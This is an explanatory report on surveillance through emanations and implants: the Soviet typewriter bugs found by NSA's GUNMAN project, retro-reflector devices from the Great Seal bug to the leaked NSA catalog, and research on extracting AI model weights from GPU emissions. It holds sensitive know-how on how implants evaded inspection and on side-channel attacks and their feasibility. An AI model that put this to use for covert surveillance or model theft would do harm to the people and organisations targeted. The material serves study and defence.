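In Moscow they found, besides microphones, a large metal grid carefully buried in the cement of the ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it. Another wire ended in a fine mesh of hair-like wires. NSA's history gives no purpose for either. A large conductor a few feet above the machines would have worked as an antenna in the near field, where their signals were strongest, and the wire could have carried them out. If that was the grid's purpose, the Soviets were collecting radio emanations from inside the building as well as sound. But nobody has published a test of the grid, so this is only a plausible guess.

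It is also unclear how much the Soviets learned. The State Department's *Estimate of Damage to U.S. Foreign Policy Interests* (1964) called the results of its review "paradoxical". An assessment that the State Department has since published found no important damage to foreign policy in the telegraph traffic from 1953 to 1964, but it left room for doubt because the Americans did not know everything the Soviets had decided. This is weak evidence that the messages were safe, because a service that can read another government's messages has good reason not to act on them in ways that government would notice. In *Side Channels*, Anderson writes that the Soviets became very good at exploiting emanations, and that the Americans and British fell back on enciphering their more secret messages by hand until they could put their cipher machines in shielded rooms.

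By June 1964 the Moscow embassy had new secure rooms, which a White House official inspected and described in *Bugging of the U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1964). The State Department also brought in Seabees, the US Navy's construction troops, to search its embassies for devices and keep Soviet-bloc workmen from installing new ones, according to the department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security*.

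### Sixteen typewriters

A microphone picks up accidental noise that the listener must interpret. From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence used a device that instead measured a typewriter's moving parts directly and sent the results out by radio. NSA found these implants through a project it called GUNMAN. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) tells the project's history from the agency's files and interviews with people who worked on it. NSA brought 44 typewriters back from the US embassy in Moscow and found implants in six. Inspectors whom NSA then trained found seven more in Moscow and three in the US consulate in Leningrad. Of the 16 typewriters with implants, twelve were IBM Selectric IIs and four were Selectric IIIs.

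A Selectric prints with a ball that has the characters on its surface. According to Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, the machine tilts the ball to one of four rows and turns it to one of 11 positions in that row, for a total of 44. The Shift key turns the ball halfway around to a second set of 44. Six metal arms, called bails in NSA's history, control the tilt and the smaller turns. Each arm either moves or stays still, and the resulting pattern identifies the position.

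The Soviets replaced the six arms with nonmagnetic copies that each had a strong magnet in the tip. They also replaced an aluminum support bar under the keyboard with a hollow one that held six magnetic sensors and the rest of the electronics. When an arm moved, the sensor beside it detected the change in the magnetic field through the aluminum. The electronics reduced the six bits from the sensors to a four-bit code and stored up to eight codes. When the store was full, a transmitter in the bar sent all 32 bits in one short burst at around 30, 60 or 90 megahertz.

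Four bits allow only 16 codes for the 44 positions, so some characters must have shared a code. NSA's history doesn't explain how the Soviets assigned them. Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters had their own codes and the rarer ones shared. The implant also could not detect a space, a backspace, a shift or the hyphen, which is at the ball's resting position. Even with all six bits, "Send Tu-95 report" would have come out as "sendtu95report". English is predictable enough that a reader can usually fill such gaps, and Maneki reports that NSA's analysts concluded the Soviets had probably used probability to recover the text.

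When the story became public in 1985, a bugging expert suggested in *Discover* magazine that the device was a simple microphone and a computer identified each letter from the time the ball took to turn. An NSA engineer who helped take the implant apart said it used neither sound nor timing. Conversation and other typewriters in the room would disturb a microphone but not a magnetic sensor.

The Soviets kept improving the design, and NSA identified five versions. The early ones ran on eight to ten small batteries. Later ones could draw power from the typewriter's supply, and some of these could detect whether the machine was switched on. The Soviets could also turn the implants on and off by remote control. The shipping dates are from NSA's reports, as given by Maneki and Crypto Museum.

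| Shipped | Destination | Bugged typewriters | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | Battery |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | Mains |
| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | Mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | Battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | Mains |

According to Maneki, the United States had until then believed that the Soviets spied on its embassies only with microphones and similar devices for overhearing conversation. This account is hard to reconcile with the grid of 1964, which NSA already knew about. But the Americans had never before found a Soviet implant in a machine that handled written plaintext, as the typewriters did.

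### Through customs

The NSA estimated that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. The difficult part was getting time alone with the typewriter. The FBI concluded that Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs officials had the typewriters, before the machines reached the embassy or consulate. Investigators found no sign that an American had helped.

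The way the Americans shipped their typewriters made this easy. According to Crypto Museum, they sent equipment for classified work by special courier, but sent typewriters through regular channels in batches of office furniture, without packaging that would reveal tampering. Crypto Museum estimates that the whole job, including unpacking and repacking, would have taken less than an hour.

The customs explanation is inferred from opportunity, and the FBI had little evidence to check it against. Its investigators couldn't establish when each bugged typewriter had arrived, which room it had stood in or who had used it, because the State Department's posts routinely destroyed their records every two years and the staff changed about as often. This also makes the damage hard to assess. Maneki calls the typewriters a lucrative source for the Soviets, but the published history doesn't identify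 any particular document the Soviets read.

The KGB may have known which typewriters to bug. Crypto Museum suggests that it could have looked for machines with TEMPEST modifications, which suppress accidental signals, because the Americans would bother to modify only machines meant for secrets.

The numbers fit the idea that whoever planted the implants chose particular typewriters. NSA needed 250 replacement Selectrics for Moscow but could find only 50, so it replaced the typewriters in the most sensitive areas. Of the 44 that came back, 14 percent had implants. If the embassy had about 250 typewriters, the seven bugged ones found later were only about 3 percent of the rest. The comparison is rough, because inspectors in the field may have missed some implants and staff may have moved typewriters between offices after they arrived.

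The new embassy building in Moscow gave the Soviets much better access than a customs shed. ADST, an American organization that collects diplomats' oral histories, traces the problem to 1972, when the United States agreed to give the Soviets responsibility for construction. Soviet workers began building in 1979, using Soviet materials. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*, construction stopped in 1985 after American experts decided that listening devices had made the building unusable for private conversation. The experts eventually found that workers had hidden a vast array of objects in the concrete.

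An embassy can replace a typewriter in an afternoon, but it cannot easily remove devices built into its concrete. The United States rejected the building as it stood and did not use it as its embassy until after the Cold War. Anderson's *Side Channels* describes how Britain's counterintelligence service tore down and rebuilt much of a new headquarters, at a cost of about $50 million, on the mere suspicion of similar devices. The suspicion arose because an employee of one of the building contractors had past links to the Provisional IRA.

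### Why inspectors missed the typewriters

American teams searched the Moscow embassy for bugs during the eight years the implants were there. Much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. They looked for transmitters with a spectrum analyzer, which displays the strength of radio signals at different frequencies. The older models had no memory, so a burst from an implant was over before the operator could recognize it. The bursts also came at irregular intervals, because their timing depended on how fast somebody was typing. If the Soviets knew a team was in the building, they could switch the implants off.

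The Soviets also set the implants to transmit very close to the frequencies of their own television stations. A weak burst next to a strong broadcast is easy to overlook on an analyzer. Soviet operators could find the signal much more easily because they knew exactly where to tune and what it looked like. Maneki thinks newer analyzers, which could add up energy over time, might have found the implants. The team would still have needed some luck, since the typewriter and the implant both had to be on while the analyzer covered the right frequencies.

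Another tool, the nonlinear junction detector, can find electronics that are switched off. It sends out a weak radio signal, and nearby transistors and diodes return some of that energy at multiples of the signal's frequency. The Soviets had designed the implant to filter out those multiples, so NSA concluded that the Soviets knew which tools the American teams used. Anderson points out that these detectors aren't much help when a bug is in or near legitimate equipment.

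Looking at the typewriter didn't help either, because the hollow bar looked like a single piece of metal and an NSA engineer could not see that it opened. In 1978 a technician X-rayed typewriters in the embassy, but assumed that any bug would run on mains power and so checked only the motor, the switch and the motor's start capacitor, and found nothing. Maneki explains that the implants of the time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. This doesn't quite fit the shipping dates, because one mains-powered implant had left for Moscow in November 1977. The technician may not have examined that machine, or it may have arrived after the inspection.

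The Soviets' own rules were also a clue. They prohibited their staff from typing classified material on electric typewriters and sent manual ones to their embassies in diplomatic pouches. Despite this and other signs, the State Department did nothing to protect its typewriters.

### Finding the bar

The discovery began in August 1983, when NSA learned that a friendly country had found a Soviet implant in its own embassy. Maneki does not name the country, but Crypto Museum, relying on a Russian journalist's article, identifies it as France and says the implant was in a teleprinter in Moscow. NSA's analysts judged that the device had taken so much money and industrial capacity to make that there were probably others.

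NSA decided to remove the embassy's electronic equipment rather than search the building again. It could examine the machines more thoroughly at home, and the Soviets would have less chance to interfere. The Soviets had previously poisoned or otherwise injured foreign technicians who investigated bugs. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. That spring the team moved about 10 tons of new equipment into the embassy and 11 tons of material out, most of it by hand because the Soviets had turned off the elevator. The ambassador told his staff the swap was a communications upgrade.

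NSA took apart and X-rayed each new machine before shipping it, and kept a record to compare it against when it came back. It sealed the machines in plastic bags that it believed the Soviets could not copy, and put microscopic marks on the staples in the burlap around the crates. As far as NSA could tell, nobody tampered with the shipment in either direction.

About 25 people searched the old equipment, much of it in trailers at NSA's headquarters. They looked at each item, X-rayed it and compared the image with that of a known standard. This method works even when an implant is switched off, because the implant's parts only have to look different from the ones that belong there. The team began with the cipher machines, where many of them expected to find the bug. On the evening of July 23, 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric typewriter.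 The technician then X-rayed the whole machine, and the images of the keyboard showed circuits inside the metal bar.

The comparison still needed judgment. Engineers argued the next morning about whether the device was a bug, because some typewriters had electronic memory that could explain extra circuits. The number of circuits inside a structural bar convinced them that it was. The technician thought the find was lucky and said it would have been easy to miss after so many hours looking at X-rays.

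Searching by X-ray was also slow and expensive. NSA used 10,000 sheets of Polaroid X-ray film, when Polaroid made only about 3,000 a year. Finding the first device made the others easier to find, because inspectors elsewhere then knew which part of a Selectric to X-ray.

### A receiver close by

The implant replaced a weak accidental signal with one that Soviet engineers had designed, so they could choose its frequency and limit it to keystrokes. But it did not give them a longer range. NSA had read the accidental emissions of a Flexowriter from as far as 3,200 feet, and the signal from the bugged Selectrics probably faded much sooner.

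The implant's signal was weak partly because its designers kept the power low to save the batteries and avoid detection. The typewriter's heavy aluminum frame also blocked part of the signal, and the implant used some of the machine's metal linkage as an antenna. At 60 megahertz the wavelength is five meters, so a simple efficient antenna would be about 2.5 meters long, much longer than a typewriter. Crypto Museum concludes that the Soviets must have been listening from right beside the embassy, or even from somewhere close to the typewriter's room. NSA's history places the listening post nearby but gives no address or distance.

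The early implants may have needed help to reach even that far. In 1978 inspectors found an antenna in a chimney in the south wing of the embassy, and American intelligence never worked out what it was for. Its length suited 60 and 90 megahertz, two of the three frequencies NSA later found in the implants. Crypto Museum thinks it picked up the weak bursts inside the building and passed them to the listening post. It had no power supply of its own, so it would have worked by carrying the signal from a place with poor reception to one with better reception. The match in frequency is good circumstantial evidence for this, but nobody has reported a test with an actual implant.

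The need for a receiver therefore gave the Americans a chance to find the typewriters six years earlier. An antenna cut for particular frequencies shows roughly where in the spectrum to look for a transmitter. Inspectors who had understood the antenna could have monitored those two bands for weeks while people typed, instead of searching the whole spectrum for the length of a visit.

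## What did a radio beam aimed at the building make possible?

The typewriter implants in Moscow made their own radio signal, so Soviet engineers had to fit a transmitter and a power source into a metal bar. When a spy aims a radio beam at the building instead, the transmitter stays outside. The device inside only has to change how it reflects the beam in step with sound or data, so it can be tiny and may need no battery. But the spy has to send out radio energy that others can detect, and the signal has to travel to the device and back.

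### How a reflection carries data

An antenna that receives a radio wave passes energy to whatever is connected to it, known as the load. How much the load absorbs depends on its impedance, or opposition to alternating current. The antenna sends some of the rest back out as a radio wave. Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflecthernet*, describe this with a reflection coefficient:

Γ = (Z_load − Z_ant*) / (Z_load + Z_ant)

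Z_load and Z_ant are the impedances of the load and the antenna. The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which makes no difference if the antenna behaves like a resistor. For a 73-ohm antenna, the coefficient is 0 (no reflection) with a 73-ohm load and 1 (full reflection) with the load disconnected.

A retro-reflector switches between two such states. In a common design, the wire that carries the secret controls a transistor that connects or disconnects the two halves of an antenna, so the reflection changes with the bits on the wire. The antenna is usually improvised, often from the cable's own shielding, so the coefficient never fully reaches 0 or 1, but the receiver only has to tell the two states apart.

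That can be hard, because walls and furniture reflect the beam too, and some of it goes straight from the transmitter to the receiver. The implant adds a small variation to a much larger steady signal. A stronger beam strengthens both, and at some point the steady part overloads the receiver.

The signal also weakens faster with distance than it does for a listener who only receives, because the beam spreads out on the way in and the reflection spreads out again on the way back. If the transmitter and receiver are side by side, the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance. Doubling the distance therefore takes 16 times the transmitter power, a 12 dB increase, whereas a listener who only receives loses 6 dB. A spy can also put the transmitter and receiver in different places. The loss depends on the product of their distances from the implant, so in free space a transmitter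 at 10 meters and a receiver at 250 meters give the same loss as both at 50 meters.

### The carving in the ambassador's residence

On August 4, 1945, Soviet schoolchildren gave the US ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States. It passed a routine X-ray check and hung in the ambassador's residence until 1952, when the State Department found a listening device inside.

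The device had no battery. It was a metal cavity with a thin diaphragm, attached to a wire antenna. Such a cavity resonates at a particular radio frequency, much as a bottle resonates at a particular pitch when someone blows across it. Speech in the room moved the diaphragm, which changed the resonance and therefore the load on the antenna, so the radio waves the antenna reflected varied with the speech. According to NSA's *Cold War* (2021), a museum exhibit, the Soviets sent the radio waves from a van parked outside and detected the changes in the reflection.

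The Soviets didn't have to break in to install the device, because the Americans hung it on the wall themselves. But the Soviets could listen only while they had a transmitter and a receiver within range. Maneki writes that the device was undetectable unless it was in use. Motherboard's *Let's Play NSA! The Hackers Open-Sourcing Top Secret Spy Tools* traces its accidental discovery to a British radio technician in Moscow who was listening to Russian air traffic.

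The United States made the device public in May 1960, when Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge showed the carving to the UN Security Council during the dispute over the U-2 spy plane. CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* calls the damage from Soviet listening difficult to determine. Both the CIA and Maneki refer to six years of possible listening, although the device was discovered about seven years after the gift.

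### The leaked catalog

The NSA catalog that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 lists modern equipment of the same kind. The entries date from around 2008, and Illinois Public Media's *Report Details NSA’s Alleged High-Tech Tricks For Snaring Data* quotes the magazine's warning that the catalog "is not up to date". Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, reprinted the entries on a blog in 2014. Three of them describe retro-reflectors that pick up data or sound and are priced at $30 each.

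| Implant | What someone had to install | What had to be outside | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEMASTER | A tap on the red line of a monitor cable | A radar unit, and a processor to rebuild the picture | Operational |
| SURLYSPAWN | A small board on the data line from a keyboard | A nearby radar unit, and equipment to recover the keystrokes | Processing still in development |
| LOUDAUTO | A microphone and reflector in the room, with a battery | A nearby radar unit, and equipment to recover the sound | Processing still in development |

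An analog monitor cable has separate wires for red, green and blue. According to the entry in Schneier on Security's *RAGEMASTER* (2014), the NSA found through testing that the red wire gave the clearest picture. The implant usually went inside the ferrite, the lump near the end of many video cables that suppresses interference. The reflected signal did not include the timing of the picture's lines and frames, so the processor had to recreate it, as van Eck's add-on circuit had done.

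Granier and Sarrazin (2026), in *Radio-Frequency Retroreflector Attacks*, read a doctored monitor cable from a few meters away but recovered only the color whose line the implant tapped. With a tap on the red line, red text on a white background would disappear, because the red signal is fully on for both colors.

The same catalog entry describes RAGEMASTER as making it easier to collect a video signal that NSA had already code-named VAGRANT. This suggests that NSA could sometimes get a picture by aiming a radio beam at an unmodified cable.

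The keyboard implant in Schneier on Security's *SURLYSPAWN* (2014) worked less directly. It generated a square wave whose frequency shifted up or down with the keyboard data. This wave switched the reflection on and off, which moved the data to frequencies slightly above and below the beam's own, away from the steady reflections of the room. The NSA's selling point was that someone had to touch the target system only once and didn't need to install software on it.

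LOUDAUTO used a square wave in a similar way for sound. According to Schneier on Security's *LOUDAUTO* (2014), it could pick up speech at normal office volume from more than 20 feet away, though hiding it might reduce that range. It drew only 15 microamperes at 3 volts, so NSA expected the battery to self-discharge before the implant drained it. Crypto Museum's *LOUDAUTO* says the power typically came from two button cells. That doesn't fit well with NSA's expectation, because the implant would drain a 200 milliampere-hour cell in about a year and a half. Unless the battery was much larger, somebody would eventually have had to go back to replace it.

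The catalog also lists two portable transmitters, which NSA called radar units, for use with these implants. The first, described in Schneier on Security's *CTX4000* (2014), worked between 1 and 2 gigahertz and put out up to 2 watts by itself or up to 1 kilowatt with external amplifiers. Because of the fourth-power law, that 500-fold increase in power would extend the range by a factor of only 4.7. Its planned replacement, described in Schneier on Security's *PHOTOANGLO* (2014), was a joint project with GCHQ. It would fit into a slim briefcase, weigh less than 10 pounds and cost about $40,000. Its bandwidth would be 450 megahertz instead of 45, enough for faster data or a sharper picture. Its maximum power was still 2 watts, so NSA and GCHQ apparently expected to use it fairly close to the target.

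None of the five entries names a target or gives a distance between the implant and the radar unit. They show that NSA had two of these products in operation and was still working on the other three, but they don't show that any was used successfully in a particular place.

### What outsiders have managed to read

Michael Ossmann, who designs radio equipment, rebuilt some of the catalog's reflectors and presented them at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2014. The abstract in DEF CON's *The NSA Playset* (2014) calls this the first public demonstration of the modern technology. Schneier on Security's *Building Retro Reflectors* (2014) describes Ossmann's versions as little more than a tiny transistor and a two-centimeter wire. They worked on monitor cables and keyboards.

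Later researchers measured how far away the method works and how fast a signal it can read. In *A Feasibility Study of Radio-frequency Retroreflector Attack*, Wakabayashi, Maruyama and colleagues in Japan (2018) used about $5,000 of equipment to read test signals and signals from a USB keyboard. Granier and colleagues in France attacked an Ethernet cable. In *RadKey*, Wang, Qian and Zeng (2026) built a device closer to the Great Seal bug. Their device is a tag with no battery that sticks to the underside of a desk and responds to the sound and vibration of typing.

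| Test | Target | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | Repeating test pattern, 2 megabits per second | 10 m | 2 of 31 bits wrong |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | Test signal, 10 megabits per second | 1 m | Readable |
| Wakabayashi and colleagues | USB keyboard, 1.5 megabits per second | 1.5 m | 1 of 97 characters wrong |
| Granier and colleagues | Ethernet, 100 megabits per second | 3 m | Fewer than 1 bit in 10 wrong |
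| Wang and colleagues | Typing, picked up through a desk | 8 m | About 5% of characters wrong |

Wakabayashi and colleagues summarize their limits as 10 meters and 10 megabits per second, but they reached these in separate tests, not together. They also laid the test cable straight on cardboard boxes and adjusted the beam's frequency by hand for each distance. With a real keyboard, they recovered nothing at 2 meters. They blame noise and their simple decoding software, and cite the rule that radio power falls with the square of the distance. A reflected signal loses twice as many decibels as that rule implies, about 5 dB between 1.5 and 2 meters, which makes the sudden failure less surprising.

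The Ethernet test is the most impressive for speed. A 100-megabit link sends 125 million symbols a second in each direction, using three voltage levels. The implant, made of two diodes and two resistors, can detect only whether the voltage is zero. That is enough to recover the data, because the link encodes a 1 as a change to the next voltage level and a 0 as no change, and every change starts or ends at zero.

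Granier and colleagues describe the recovery at 3 meters as nearly complete, which seems generous. If one bit in ten were wrong and the errors were independent, only about 43 percent of bytes would be intact. They show a packet with about one bit in a hundred wrong, measured at 4 meters in a chamber that absorbs stray reflections. By their estimate, their receiver's memory filled in about two milliseconds, long enough for at most 25 kilobytes of traffic. They suggest streaming the samples to external storage but haven't demonstrated it.

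Such an implant has other limits. Each one reads only one direction of the link, and if the traffic is encrypted, the spy gets it only in encrypted form. On a gigabit link, the implant can be built to disable some of the wires and force the connection down to 100 megabits, but software at either end could notice the change.

Range is a bigger problem. The office test used a beam of 20 milliwatts. By the fourth-power law, the same result would take about 80 watts from 24 meters, the distance at Varick Street, and about 15 megawatts from 500 meters. Better antennas help a lot, because their gain counts once on the way in and again on the way out. If each antenna had 20 dB more gain, 1.5 kilowatts would be enough at 500 meters, but at the test's frequencies the dishes would have to be roughly three meters across. These figures assume open air and a receiver that the beam doesn't overload. A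 wall weakens the signal twice, so Kuhn's 7 dB for concrete block becomes 14 dB.

Slow signals are easier to pick up than fast ones because the receiver needs less bandwidth and so takes in less noise. A receiver for this Ethernet signal needs a bandwidth of at least 125 megahertz and takes in about 46 dB more noise than a 3-kilohertz receiver for speech. This helps explain how Wang and colleagues could read typing through 15 centimeters of concrete. Their tag also receives the beam at 915 megahertz and returns a signal at 515 megahertz, so the receiver can filter out the beam. They used a 1-watt transmitter, and the tag worked up to 1.2 meters from the keyboard.

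A small language model also corrected the text and used the corrections to retrain the system as people typed. Without it, about 24 percent of characters were wrong at 8 meters. The model is less useful for passwords and other text that isn't ordinary language, for which accuracy was about 88 percent, compared with 98 percent for sentences. If the errors are independent, a 12-character password would be recovered in full only about 22 percent of the time, though a spy who captures it every morning can compare several attempts.

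### Finding the implant, or the beam

A search for transmitters won't find a reflector while the beam is off, because the reflector isn't transmitting. A nonlinear junction detector is of little use so close to a computer. Wakabayashi and colleagues point out that if someone put the implant in a cable at the factory, an inspector has no clean measurement to compare with and so can't look for a change in the cable's electrical behavior. Comparing X-rays of the cable with those of a known clean one, as NSA did with the typewriters, would probably work better. A tag under a desk is easier to find by looking.

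The beam is much easier to detect than the implant, because defenders at the building can receive it directly, while the spy has to work with the small part that returns. Suppose a 2-watt transmitter at 1.5 gigahertz uses an antenna with 10 dB of gain from 50 meters away. In open air, a simple antenna at the target would collect about two microwatts. A cell phone can work with less than a millionth of that. Defenders can also estimate the beam's source by taking bearings from several places, which puts the people running it at risk.

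But somebody has to be monitoring while the beam is on. A spy can use it only during important meetings, or choose a frequency near other strong transmitters. A briefcase-sized unit can also sit in a rented room or a parked van without attracting attention. A defender with no authority over the neighboring buildings may be able to locate the transmitter but not remove it.

From about 1953 until the late 1970s, the Soviets aimed microwaves at the US embassy in Moscow, which the Americans called the Moscow Signal. Its purpose is still disputed. It may have been meant to activate or read hidden devices, to jam American listening equipment in the embassy, or to affect the health of the people inside. The implants in the typewriters don't settle the question, because they had their own transmitters and power. The Moscow Signal is therefore good evidence that a state could keep a beam on a building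 for decades, but not that the Soviets got any information from it.

Official histories are of little use for understanding illumination beyond the Great Seal. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted "Flooding" section of NSA's TEMPEST history concerns beams like these.

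## Do GPUs give away model weights through their own emissions?

Model weights are never typed or displayed on a screen, so an eavesdropper can learn them only from the emissions of the chip that computes with them. Researchers have recovered some weights from small GPUs with a probe placed almost against the hardware. Whether this would work at a data center depends largely on how many traces, or recordings of the emissions, the method needs, because that number rises steeply as the signal weakens.

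### Testing guesses against traces

Most of an AI model's computing time goes to multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. The chip keeps the running total in a register, a small store inside the processor, and overwrites it after each step. The emission during each overwrite depends partly on how many bits change.

Suppose the register holds zero, the input is 5 and the weight is 3. The total becomes 15, which is 1111 in binary, so four bits change. With a weight of 4, the total would be 20, or 10100, and only two bits would change. An observer who knows the input can calculate how many bits each possible weight would change. One trace is rarely enough to identify the weight, because noise hides the difference and different weights often change the same number of bits. With an input of 6, for instance, weights of 3 and 4 both change two bits.

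The observer therefore records many traces with different inputs. For each guess at the weight, a computer calculates how well the predicted bit changes match the measured emissions. With enough traces, the right weight should give the best match. The observer then uses that weight to calculate the next running total and tests guesses for the next weight. The same traces can be used to find many weights because each trace records the chip using one weight after another. Cryptographers developed this method, called correlation analysis, to recover cipher keys.

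Methods of this kind need few traces on a simple processor. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) recovered one 32-bit weight from a microcontroller running at about 7 megahertz. With 171 traces, the researchers got every bit right in 99 percent of attempts. They had first recorded 50,000 traces on the same board with known weights to learn how its power draw varied with the result.

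### Why parallel work blurs the signal

A GPU does thousands of multiplications at once, and a distant sensor picks up the sum of their emissions. If the observer is testing guesses for one weight, the emissions from multiplications that use other weights are noise. Guessing several weights together soon becomes impossible, because eight 8-bit weights have about 18 quintillion combinations.

Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, measured the effect on a programmable chip where they could choose the number of multipliers. The multipliers all received the same input at the same time, as is common in AI hardware, so their power draw rose and fell partly together, and wrong guesses at a weight also matched the power draw fairly well. In a noiseless simulation, the right weight stopped standing out at about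 15 multipliers. On the real chip, which ran at only 1 megahertz, they could no longer identify it at eight multipliers, even with 100,000 traces.

These limits apply when an attacker measures the power draw of the whole chip. A small probe over one part of the chip picks up mostly that part's signal, and Brosch and colleagues conclude that attacks on more parallel hardware need such a probe.

### From structure to weights

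A whole-GPU signal can still reveal the structure of a neural network, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable. The GPU finishes one kind of operation before it starts the next, and its power draw drops sharply in between. The researchers trained a neural network on such recordings to identify each operation, and they reconstructed the complete structure of large image-recognition networks. The signal depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, but the actual numbers had no visible effect on it, so a sensor like this reveals nothing about the weights.

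In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover weights from a GPU through physical leakage. They attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA computers for devices such as robots and cameras. They removed the heatsinks and cooled the chips with a fan. On the Jetson Nano, a good place for the probe was between two capacitors in the power circuit.

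From that spot they recovered 9,564 parameters in the first two layers of an image-recognition network, which they had filled with random values. A single 16-bit parameter could take up to 20 million traces. Recording took ten days, and computing each weight took another six minutes. On the Orin Nano, 8-bit weights needed about 300,000 traces on average.

Each Jetson Nano trace had 400,000 samples, so 20 million traces would take up about 8 terabytes at one byte per sample. The recovered parameters would fit in 19 kilobytes. A spy could discard most of the samples, because each weight leaks only at certain moments, but would first need to find those moments using an identical device.

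### What Kraken recovered

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose circuits. Current AI models do most of their computation in Tensor Cores, circuits designed specifically to multiply blocks of numbers. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, March 2026) recovered weights from Tensor Cores as well.

The method makes some of the parallel work useful to the observer. In the network Horvath and colleagues attacked, a Tensor Core instruction multiplied each weight by values from 16 different inputs. They predicted the total bit changes for all 16 results, instead of predicting the changes for one and treating the other 15 as noise.

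Researchers placed a probe over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. Each result depended on four 8-bit weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Because the researchers controlled the inputs, they could set three of the four to zero and test only 256 values at a time.

The paper gives both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces needed, without explaining the difference. The same weight affects the emission at several moments in one trace, because the chip applies it to different parts of an image. When the researchers combined three such moments, the correct value for one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

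*Kraken* presents its method as a large improvement on *BarraCUDA*, which it says needed millions of traces. *BarraCUDA* did need that many for 16-bit weights on the older board, but it reported an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. *Kraken*'s test was harder in other ways, with Tensor Cores and a faster clock, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### The second layer is harder than the first

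A layer of 288 weights is a tiny part of a modern model, and extraction gets harder with depth. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) simulated the extraction of whole networks. Three of its authors also worked on *Kraken*, so this is partly a test of their own approach.

They found two main problems. The first is rounding in floating-point numbers, which most large models use and which keep a fixed number of significant digits. When the chip adds a small product to a large total, it drops the last digits, so two slightly different weights can give exactly the same result. The second problem is that the observer has to know the numbers going into each layer. For the second layer, those numbers come from the first, so the observer has to calculate them from weights already recovered, including any that are wrong. Numbers in deeper layers also tend to vary less from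 one input to the next, so the observer has less to compare.

Even in a simulation with no noise, the number of traces needed rose quickly with the number of layers. Qaiss and colleagues needed 5,000 traces to make a working copy of an 8-layer network and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For a 21-layer network, 200,000 were not enough. The copies only had to classify images as accurately as the originals. Recovering every weight exactly was much harder, and 150,000 traces were not enough even for the smallest network. For comparison, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover the key of AES, a common cipher, in a noiseless simulation.

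They then added noise until their simulation matched *BarraCUDA*'s success rate. As in *BarraCUDA*, the weights were random and the attack used correct values for everything earlier in the calculation. With 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered 86 percent of the first layer and 76 percent of the second. When they switched to a trained network and let errors carry forward, these figures fell to 34 percent and under 2 percent.

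This is good evidence that current methods can't extract a whole model from a GPU, though it comes from simulation and better methods may appear. A thief may not need the whole model. Qaiss and colleagues found that recovering the early layers reduced the data needed to train a copy. They think models that compute with integers might be easier targets, but did not test any.

Computing time is another obstacle. The work divides easily among machines, but at *BarraCUDA*'s rate of six minutes per weight, a million machines would need about 32 years to recover the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Faster software would help, but the rate would have to improve by several orders of magnitude.

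### Listening from a meter away, and from 500

Horvath and colleagues also tried listening without touching the hardware. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. They placed an antenna 100 centimeters away, behind a sheet of glass, and tuned the receiver to 2.565 gigahertz, the GPU's normal boosted clock frequency.

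The researchers recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the repeats. Each result in the chip's registers depended on eight weights. They assumed they already knew seven and tested 5,106 candidates for the eighth. They show results for three weights, whose true values ranked 0, 4 and 11, where 0 is the top of the list. Guesswork would put a given weight's true value in the top 12 only about once in 425 tries, so the weights almost certainly do leak at that distance. But the true value ranked first for only one of the three weights, and the paper gives no success rate for a larger set.

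Knowing the seven neighbors also made the task far easier. Without them, an attacker would have to guess their combined contribution too, which could mean testing about 22 trillion combinations for each weight. That contribution would also have to stay the same from trace to trace. This is difficult with a language model, because a user can choose the words but not the fixed lists of numbers the model converts them into. Horvath and colleagues say exploiting leakage at this range is not yet practical. They suggest an attacker might want only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a public model.

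They did not test longer distances. The figures below are a rough estimate, not a published result, of what it would take to get the same rankings from 500 meters. In open air, moving from 1 meter to 500 weakens the signal by 54 dB, to about 1/250,000 of its power. If the number of traces needed rises as fast as the signal-to-noise ratio falls, 500 billion would be needed instead of 2 million. The times assume 23 traces a second, roughly the rate at which *BarraCUDA* could have recorded 20 million in ten days.

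| Conditions | Change in signal | Traces | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 meter, through glass, as tested | none | 2 million | 1 day |
| 500 meters, open air, same antenna | −54 dB | 500 billion | about 680 years |
| The same, with a 3-meter dish | −18 dB | 130 million | 2 months |
| The same dish, with one concrete-block wall in the way | −25 dB | 630 million | 10 months |

The dish makes a large difference, with about 36 dB of gain at this frequency. The table counts all of that gain as an improvement, but the real improvement would be smaller because the antenna in the test was itself directional. A 3-meter dish pointed at a data center is also hard to hide. Still, distance alone doesn't rule the attack out, and a defender would rely mostly on the building and on what goes on inside it.

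The estimate also favors the spy in other ways. It assumes the GPU is alone and that the spy knows the inputs and can have each one repeated 500 times. Even then, the spy would have a short list of candidates for a few weights whose neighbors were already known.

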